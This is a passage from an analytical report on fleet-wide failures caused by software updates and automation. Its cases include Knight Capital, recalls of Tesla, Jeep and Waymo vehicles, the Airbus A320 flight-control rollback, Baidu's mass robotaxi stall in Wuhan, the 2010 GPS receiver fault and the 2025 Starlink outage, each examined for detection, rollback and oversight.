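The case is a poor guide to how often such failures happen. *Quantifying Automation Risk* estimates this with a formula in which the expected loss equals the chance of a faulty installation, times the chance that the fault does harm, times the most the firm could lose. It takes Knight's actual loss of $440 million as the expected loss, with a 0.9 chance of harm and an estimated maximum loss of $500 million, and gets 440 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or about a 98 percent chance of failure each time Knight installed software. But an expected loss is an average over all installations, including those that go well. The paper uses the loss from one installation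 known to have gone wrong, so the result is bound to be close to 100 percent.

### Earlier warnings and later rules

In 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's systems before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that they satisfied it. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

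A smaller accident followed that October, when one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster recovery exercise after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for fixing only "the exact problem at hand".

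In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its loss from the failure, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule. Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers must ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm, as Pfeifer (2013) reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*.

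Knight lost its independence after the failure. Its shares closed at $10.33 the day before the failure and at $2.58 two days later. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. In July 2013, Knight merged with Getco, an automated trading firm and one of those investors.

The stock exchanges responded with kill switches, which would let them cut off a firm whose orders had gone wrong. Four exchange operators, including NYSE Euronext and Nasdaq, said in September 2012 that they would be ready to introduce them, according to Markets Media. At an SEC meeting the following month, Chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch would be better than one with changing thresholds.

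*SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA, reports that the industry panellists agreed simplicity mattered but wanted several layers and thresholds to avoid cutting off a firm at the wrong moment. They also wanted time to talk before anyone used the switch to cut off a firm. Their concern was reasonable, because a broker cut off by mistake cannot complete its customers' trades. But the exchange did talk to Knight on 1 August, and at the rate Knight was losing money, a ten-minute conversation would have cost it about $100 million.

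## Faulty updates to cars and airliners

Knight could have disconnected its faulty system without putting anyone in physical danger, but cars and airliners carry people at speed, so stopping them can itself be dangerous. In October 2021 an update made some Tesla cars brake for no reason. In October 2025 an update made Jeeps lose power on the road, and in November regulators ordered airlines to remove a recent version of the flight-control software from Airbus jets.

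### When the update is the repair

American carmakers often announce "over-the-air recalls". In most of these, a software update repairs a fault the cars already had, as when Waymo recalled its driverless taxis. A recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and must then tell owners and fix the cars. If the defect is in the software, the manufacturer can often fix it with an update, without the car going to a garage.

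Some recalls concern software that worked as its designers intended. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* describes a feature the company designed to let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, provided the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

The number of over-the-air recalls is a poor measure of how often updates go wrong. In the Tesla and Jeep recalls described below, the update itself caused the fault.

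### Tesla, October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" driver-assistance system. The next morning, some of them began reporting collision warnings and emergency braking when there was nothing to avoid. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* collected drivers' descriptions, including "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

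Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the fault to communication between two of the car's computer chips. When a parked Tesla is monitoring its surroundings with its cameras or waiting for its owner to summon it, one of the chips sleeps to save power. With the new version, the two chips could lose contact as the car woke up. The video neural networks on the chip that had been asleep then ran unevenly, and sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles, as if they were travelling backwards. In response, the car warned the driver or braked.

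This was a commission failure, and its main danger was that the car behind might not stop in time. The fault was also easy to miss in testing, because a test drive that began with the car fully awake would not have triggered it.

On Sunday, within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warning and automatic braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the faulty release.

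Switching off the automatic braking replaced a commission failure with an omission failure. For about a day, some cars would not have braked by themselves even for a real obstacle. That trade was reasonable because each car had a driver who could brake.

The faulty version reached 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been about the fault, roughly one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. In its first recall report, filed on 29 October, Tesla put the total at 11,704 and said that all but 17 had installed the correction. The last cars had the correction by 12 November. Cars were exposed to the fault for at most 20 days, and most for one or two.

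Tesla's test group worked as the first stage of a staged rollout, although Tesla does not describe it this way. Its members had agreed to try unfinished software, and the faulty version reached no one else. The gradual rollouts at Google, CrowdStrike and Knight missed their faults because the triggers came later. Tesla's fault was triggered when a parked car woke up, which happened to many of the test cars within hours.

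### Jeep, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, began installing an update for the telematics box, the unit that handles the car's wireless communication. The trade publication WardsAuto calls it an infotainment update. Some of the cars then lost power while being driven.

The telematics box exchanges messages with the hybrid control processor, the computer that manages the car's drive system. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed by FCA US, the North American arm of the carmaker Stellantis, the new software could leave this communication incomplete, which could make the processor reset. If it reset on the road, the car lost drive power without warning. The report does not explain what in the new software interrupted the messages.

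The update made the car stop working rather than take a wrong action, but losing power on a motorway is more dangerous than an office computer crashing. It also did damage outside the part it was meant to change, since nobody had altered the software that drives the wheels. A carmaker that treats a radio unit as harmless could make the same kind of mistake that CrowdStrike made with its rule files.

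Jeep withdrew the update soon after releasing it, but many owners had already downloaded it. On 11 October a Jeep customer service representative asked members of an owners' forum not to install it and promised that dealers would not charge diagnostic fees for cars towed in that weekend. Owners who did not read the forum could easily have missed the warning.

Customer service staff were already warning people three days before the company's safety office opened an investigation on Tuesday 14 October. NHTSA called that day to say it had received more than 200 complaints, and Transport Canada wrote that it had seven. By then the company had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might concern the fault, the earliest from the day of the release. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

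FCA US decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect and filed the recall the next day. The recall covers 24,238 vehicles in the United States, and The Car Guide (2025) lists a further 1,707 in Canada. By the time of the filing, the company had put in place an interim fix, which it describes only as "an update to the backend policy". Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, writes that rolling back the update solves the problem and is safe because the update was not fixing anything critical. He adds that the fix came too late for owners who had already had their cars towed to a dealer.

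The permanent repair has taken much longer. On 22 October the regulator, NHTSA, asked the company in *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025) for an amended report because the first had not described a final remedy. FCA US told dealers in *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) to stop selling the affected cars, and estimated that the recall would launch before the end of the year. Owners received interim letters in November. In May 2026, seven months after the faulty release, the recall record in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025) still listed the remedy as under development.

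The exposure lasted either a week or more than seven months, depending on whether the interim fix counts as a repair. If the fix restored normal driving, as Hurd reports, a week is the fairer figure.

### Airbus, November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (Adam Report, 2026). The crew diverted to Tampa. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, report in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

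On an A320, computers turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, made by the French company Thales. The French investigators think the drop probably happened as control switched from one to the other.

At first the incident looked like a single broken part, but the fault was not limited to that part. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November that technicians had found a malfunction in the second ELAC and replaced it, and that the system had passed its tests.

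Airbus found that the fault was probably in the software. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, it sent airlines *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), which attributed the fault to the combination of one type of ELAC, called ELAC B, and software version L104. Solar flares could disturb a computer with that combination. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, forcefully enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, wrote in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the aircraft might then be unable to continue flying safely and land.

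L104 was issued as an improvement. The alert lists it as part of a modification supporting a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard". EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, later said that a software update had introduced the weakness.

#### The return to the earlier version

Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this compulsory the same day, effective from 23:59 UTC on 29 November. After that, an unmodified aircraft could make at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where technicians could do the work. The FAA issued a matching order, also on 28 November.

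Airlines could not restore the old software, L103+, over the air. On many aircraft, technicians connected to the ELACs and loaded it into one after the other. On the rest, they had to replace both computers with ones that already had it. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for each aircraft, or about 18,000 hours if all of the roughly 6,000 jets needed the change.

Airlines finished most of the work over a weekend. On 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification. Daleo's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Frontier Airlines modified 144 aircraft and cancelled no flights because of the order, and that Delta said its operations were unaffected. Airbus apologised for delays elsewhere. A Reuters report published by Dawn, *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025),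 said that the work had gone faster than expected.

The order did not ground the whole A320 family, because many of the jets did not have the faulty combination. Earlier ELAC B software was safe, as was all software for another type of computer, ELAC E. Among the older models, the alert applied only to aircraft with certain wingtips or load settings. The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of the relevant models on the US register, of which about 550, or 27 percent, might need the change. United had only six affected jets. This variety kept most of the airlines' jets flying, although they had not planned it as a defence against bad software.

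#### What set it off

In its preliminary text, published while the investigation was still open, the NTSB called the software design "a possible contributing factor". Airbus (2025) was firmer in its first public statement, saying that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. But Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said that solar radiation that day was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft. He suspects a cosmic ray from deep space. The aviation analysts at Visual Approach also reject the solar-flare explanation.

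Either kind of particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory, or the reverse. New software could make a computer more vulnerable to this because, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, software is one of the protections. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, he and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, so that if a particle corrupted one, the computer could detect the error and recover the right value from the other two. Separate computers can also check each other's results. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but he says outsiders can only guess.

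How many aircraft might have failed together depends on the type of radiation. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the 6,000 jets with the same latent defect would probably have gone wrong one at a time. A severe solar storm would raise the risk for many aircraft in the air at once, making it likely that several would be in trouble within the same hour. Regulators cited a single event in their orders.

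### Noticing, stopping and going back

| | Tesla, 2021 | Jeep, 2025 | Airbus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with the faulty software | 11,728 | 24,238 in the US | About 6,000 |
| What they did | Braked without cause | Lost drive power | One pitched down |
| Who noticed first | Drivers, the next morning | Drivers, within a day | People on one flight |
| First sign to action across the fleet | Hours | One day to a forum warning, up to a week to an interim fix | 29 days |
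| Who made the change | Tesla, remotely | FCA US, remotely | Airline technicians, by hand |
| Earlier version ready? | Yes, for at least some cars | Yes, according to Hurd | Yes |

In all three cases, the people on board noticed the fault before the manufacturer did, and they could complain to someone who had a reason to listen. A patrol drone has nobody on board, so the first people to notice it misbehaving would often be those it was watching or chasing, and a police force might mistake their complaints for the ordinary protests of suspects.

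Airbus needed 29 days, but that does not mean it was less attentive than Tesla. Its fault appeared once among thousands of aircraft, and a single failure looks like a broken part. Tesla received dozens of similar complaints in two days, which immediately pointed to the new software. A rare fault is harder to trace to a shared cause, so it can stay in a fleet for much longer, even if its worst outcome is far more serious.

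Tesla could cancel an update, switch off a safety feature and replace the software in cars that belonged to other people, and it did all of this before it decided, on the Tuesday, to declare a recall. This made the response fast, but it also meant that in those first days only the company that had caused the fault was deciding what to do about it. FCA US could also withdraw its update and change cars remotely. NHTSA reminded FCA US in a letter that selling a car with an unrepaired defect was illegal, but that rule did not take cars already on the road out of use.

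Aviation regulators have more power. Under European rules, nobody may fly an aircraft covered by a safety directive except as the directive allows. Airbus could not change the jets itself, so the work depended on thousands of technicians. Relying on technicians prevents a bad version from being installed on every aircraft overnight, but L104 still reached about 6,000 jets before anyone saw what was wrong with it.

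Going back to L103+ worked because Airbus had established that the older version did not have the same weakness, an assurance Knight's technicians lacked about the old code they restored. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that the software change took a few hours at most and could be done between flights.

Airlines that went back to L103+ lost whatever L104 had added. In July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which required airlines to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft. The directive also let them install later ELAC versions that Airbus had approved, so they no longer had to stay on L103+.

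## Driverless taxi fleets that erred or stopped together

Driverless taxis are the closest civilian parallel to an automated security force. They drive among the public with nobody at the wheel, and one company operates each fleet and supplies the software for every car in it. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had almost 4,500 in the United States in November 2026. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 in Wuhan alone. Jeep owners could decline a bad update once they had heard about it, but Waymo owns all its cars and can update the whole fleet without asking anyone.

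### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading children. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its stop sign was still out.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. The fault therefore came from the update's interaction with older code, much as Knight's reused flag did harm only where Power Peg was still installed.

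Waymo had put the release on most of its cars by mid-September. On 22 September its own monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it, which Waymo later judged to be the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

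By that account, the fleet was exposed for about two months. All 3,067 cars had the fault, but there was only one citation for every 256 cars because the fault mattered only when a car met a stopped school bus in certain circumstances. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile trial would have had about an 8 percent chance of finding the fault. The true rate of violations was higher, since police do not catch every one, but probably still too low for a short trial to find the fault.

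A fault like this looks like a handful of unrelated driving errors. In Austin, no bus driver had reported Waymo's cars to the school district. The district reviewed footage from its bus cameras only after an incident in Atlanta drew federal regulators' attention, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA had inferred sooner, from the single Atlanta incident and the fleet's mileage, that earlier incidents were likely.

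The harm from an older Waymo fault was even more spread out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars, all of which could drive into chains and gates across the road, and lists 16 such collisions over two years.

### Did the repair work?

Violations continued after the hotfix. On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the hotfix, which Waymo was still installing until 17 November.

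That cannot explain the violations in the new year. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The immediate cause of one of the January cases was a person's mistake. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but do not drive them. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

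In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the hotfix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the work was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA is also looking for what caused the later incidents, since the original fault may not explain them all. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be, because the district in Austin found violations by watching its own video.

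The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. That may have been true on average. But Waymo's cars all shared the same fault, whereas one human driver passing a school bus reveals little about what the next driver will do. Waymo also decided for itself whether to keep the fleet running while its software was in question.

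### Flooded roads and freeway work zones

Waymo filed two more recalls in the spring and summer of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and a fault involving flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and a separate fault involving freeway construction zones, so it is not an expansion of the first recall. Most of the cars must be the same, though, because the two totals add up to 7,662, far more cars than Waymo had even in November.

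The flood recall was based on a single event on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it had no final repair when it filed the recall in May. Those limits evidently did not keep every car out of the water. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

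The work-zone recall lists 13 events, which came in clusters. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. In the Bay Area cases, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. On most days no car met roadworks that the software mishandled, but when such roadworks appeared on a road the fleet was using, one car after another made the same mistake.

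In May, a Waymo drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area events, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them involved a collision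 or an injury.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It noted that the latest incidents had happened after Waymo made corrections in response to those in May. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each for 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the second concerns police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the second repair on 6 November.

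| Waymo recall | Cars covered | Known events in the recall filing | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software, complete in December 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Same-day limits on where cars drive |
| Freeway work zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Freeway limits, then new software, 16–29 June |
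| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Left all freeways; repair still in development |

Waymo could restrict where its cars went the same day it learned of a problem, while new software took weeks and did not always fix it. The restrictions worked quickly because the cars could still carry passengers on other roads, though trips that avoid freeways are slower.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

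Most of Waymo's recalls were for cars that did something wrong, but in Wuhan Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road. Traffic police began receiving reports of the stopped cars at about 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Videos showed them with their hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them.

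A traffic police officer said that 100 or more of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives 80 to 100. Baidu ran more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly a tenth of them may have stopped.

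The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media said some were stuck for nearly two hours. One passenger told a reporter that the car's screen displayed instructions to stay seated with the belt fastened and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an operator who blamed a network fault, and got out. 凤凰网 says that other passengers could not get effective help through the emergency button or the back-seat phone and had to wait for traffic police. It also says that several drivers behind the stalled cars could not avoid hitting them. Police reported that nobody was hurt.

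The cause remains unclear. The police statement, issued early the next morning, said only that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure. 凤凰网 says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a built-in fallback that stops the car where it is. That fits what the operator told the passenger, but the article gives no source, and an operator on a busy night may have known little. In early September, Baidu had still not explained the cause publicly, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Nobody has shown that a software update was at fault, so Wuhan is evidence only that a fleet can stop together.

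If the fallback did stop the cars, it may have worked as designed. When one car loses its connection, stopping with the hazard lights on is a reasonable precaution, and other drivers can go around it. But a hundred cars stopping on a city's ring roads block traffic, and a passenger on an elevated highway is not necessarily safe in a stopped car.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. In July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Some began taking passengers again in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads. The stall lasted hours, but the city's fleet was out of service for about four months.

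### San Francisco, December 2025

In December 2025 a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights and blocked streets. The most detailed figures come from a news aggregator, so they deserve some caution. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* says that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, that Waymo shut down its service, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

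The trigger was the power cut, not an update. A power cut can also overwhelm the remote staff who help the cars. A car that is unsure what to do can ask them, as the Waymo in Austin did about the school bus. During a citywide power cut, many cars may ask at once, and if requests arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the cars wait in the road.

An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help once an hour on average, and each request takes one person a minute to answer. The fleet needs 1,000 minutes of help an hour, which keeps about 17 people busy. An operator with 25 people on duty has a comfortable margin because the requests are independent. One car may need help with a parked lorry and another with a street party, so the number of requests in an hour would rarely be far from 1,000.

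Now the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. To keep all 1,000 cars moving, staff would have to answer 6,000 requests an hour, which would take at least 100 people. The 25 on duty can answer only 1,500, so each car gets an answer every 40 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 30, so about 750 cars are stationary at any moment.

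In this example, three-quarters of the fleet has stopped because the cars all need the same people at the same time, even though the operator has lost no employees and none of the cars is broken. Hiring more staff would help only if the operator paid for four times as many as it normally uses and had them ready before the lights went out. Calling people in from home would take time, and the stopped cars would block the streets until they arrived.

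Remote help can also fail when cars lose their connection. If 凤凰网 is right about Wuhan, those cars could not have received advice no matter how many staff were available. A human fallback therefore depends on a connection and remote staff that all the cars share, and a single event can make either unavailable to all of them.

Regulators have begun to address both weaknesses. A mandatory Chinese standard, which reached its final draft in June 2026, requires the car's own system to respond sensibly when communications are unstable or remote help fails, without passing the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网. This should make a mass stop less likely, but the car must then decide for itself in the cases where its designers had wanted a person to check.

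Rules that California adopted in April 2026 give emergency services more control over the fleets. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also send an electronic order for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order would work well on cars that are still moving, but it would do little for cars stopped at dark traffic lights unless the software could get them out without help.

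## Military systems that failed together

Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco because of a failure outside the cars. Armed forces also depend on systems outside their vehicles and weapons, such as satellite signals and data links. A software update to one of those systems can disable equipment that was not itself updated. This happened to thousands of American military receivers in January 2010 and to equipment along the whole Ukrainian front in July 2025.

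### GPS receivers, January 2010

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of satellites that broadcast signals, a ground control system that manages the satellites, and receivers that work out their own position from the signals. On 11 January 2010 the US Air Force installed new software, version 5.5C, in the ground control system. Some military receivers then had trouble locking on to the satellites.

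Four days earlier, the Air Force had promised a "transparent" upgrade that users would not notice. It said it had tested the system extensively and rehearsed the switch five times (SatNews, 2010). In November and December, the new software had also sent navigation data to satellites already in service without trouble.

The fault was in a security feature. Military receivers contain a module that protects them against spoofing, an enemy's use of false signals to mislead them. GPS World's *New Kid on the Block* explains that manufacturers had built in a check that a message really came from GPS, but the ground system had never used it. With version 5.5C, the ground system began sending the code the check required. Most receivers handled it correctly, but some made by Trimble had a bug and could not complete the check. Civilian receivers use different signals and had no problems.

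The new code triggered a bug that was already in the GPS receivers. CrowdStrike's fault was also in a feature that nobody had used, but CrowdStrike wrote both the feature and the file that triggered the fault. The Air Force controlled the GPS signal and Trimble had written the receivers' software, so a proper test needed equipment from both.

Apparently nobody tested the update with the affected GPS receivers. The Air Force told reporters that it had tested other receivers but had no samples of the affected type, according to Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010). Trimble had tested its receivers against the Air Force's specifications and found nothing wrong, according to CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*. The specifications were only a voluntary guide, and GPS World wrote that strict compliance might have prevented the fault. The Air Force at first blamed defective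 software in the receivers and later called the problem an incompatibility.

#### Finding the receivers

The Air Force estimated that the fault could have affected 8,000 to 10,000 of the military's more than 800,000 receivers. The share was about 1 percent because the armed forces bought receivers from several manufacturers and only two of Trimble's models had the bug. If they had bought only those two models, the same update could have cut off every receiver.

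But the 1 percent were widely scattered. The Air Force said in a contract notice, posted on 30 April and later removed, that the affected type was in at least 86 weapons systems, SpaceNews reported. Engineers identified the cause in less than two weeks, but finding the receivers was harder. A crisis team contacted military users around the world, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some did not know whether they had a Trimble receiver, because it was a card inside other equipment or in a place they could not reach. In February the Air Force gave Trimble a $900,000 contract to help find the receivers. Waymo, by comparison, has a list of all its cars and can reach each by radio.

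Trimble wrote a temporary fix, which went first into the most important systems. By early May the company had finished a permanent repair for one of the two models and had nearly finished one for the other. CBS News describes the receivers as useless "for days", but the Air Force did not say how long it took to install the temporary fix everywhere. Some receivers could therefore have been affected for a few days and others for months.

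Returning to the previous version, 5.4, would probably have ended the problem at once, since the receivers had worked with it. The Air Force decided against this because it was about to launch a new type of satellite that the older software could not manage properly. It had to choose between restoring the signal to the 1 percent of receivers that had lost it and continuing a programme meant to serve all of them.

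The best-known system affected was the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone designed to take off from aircraft carriers. The contract notice put the cost of grounding it at almost $1 million a day, although HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January* reported that it had not yet made its first flight. The Navy officer in charge of the programme said that testers found the problem in January and had a working solution within a month. A Navy spokeswoman said the problem caused no delays.

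In March the Air Force announced its next version, 5.5D. The U.S. Air Force's *Global Positioning System continues improvement initiative* (2010) quotes a colonel who said that, unlike the January upgrade, this one did not affect any user interfaces and "therefore should be transparent to the end user". The Air Force had also described the January upgrade as "transparent" beforehand. According to *NAVSTAR GPS*, a review by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), the problems prompted the Air Force to obtain a large number of receivers to test before any future change. The office had already recommended testing old and new receivers as soon as possible, and it still listed that recommendation as unmet.

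### Starlink, 24 July 2025

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's forces use thousands of its terminals for battlefield communication and some drone operations because the terminals have resisted Russian jamming and spying (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). On the evening of 24 July 2025, the service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours.

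ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, puts the start of the outage at about 19:13 UTC in its *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025). Terminals on several continents began searching for satellites but could not connect. If satellites had broken, service would have failed and recovered in one region after another as they passed overhead, since each one circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes. Every region lost service at once, so ThousandEyes concluded that the fault was in the control plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and routes their data.

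Starlink's vice president Michael Nicolls confirmed that evening that "key internal software services" had failed, according to Protz (2025), in *Starlink back online overnight*. ISPreview (2025) summarised a fuller explanation that the company later gave its resellers. SpaceX had begun installing new software on the ground computers that run the network, and a rare combination of circumstances during the installation overloaded the core network while it was redistributing traffic. The new software itself may have been sound, since the company blamed the installation procedure.

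At 10:41 pm in Ukraine, about half an hour after the outage began, the commander of the country's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front". He later wrote that the outage had ended by about 1:05 am. During the outage, drone units postponed some missions and flew others without video feeds, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). Brovdi said they also used strike drones for reconnaissance. It is unclear whether the pilots lost the video too, or only the commanders who normally watch it over the network.

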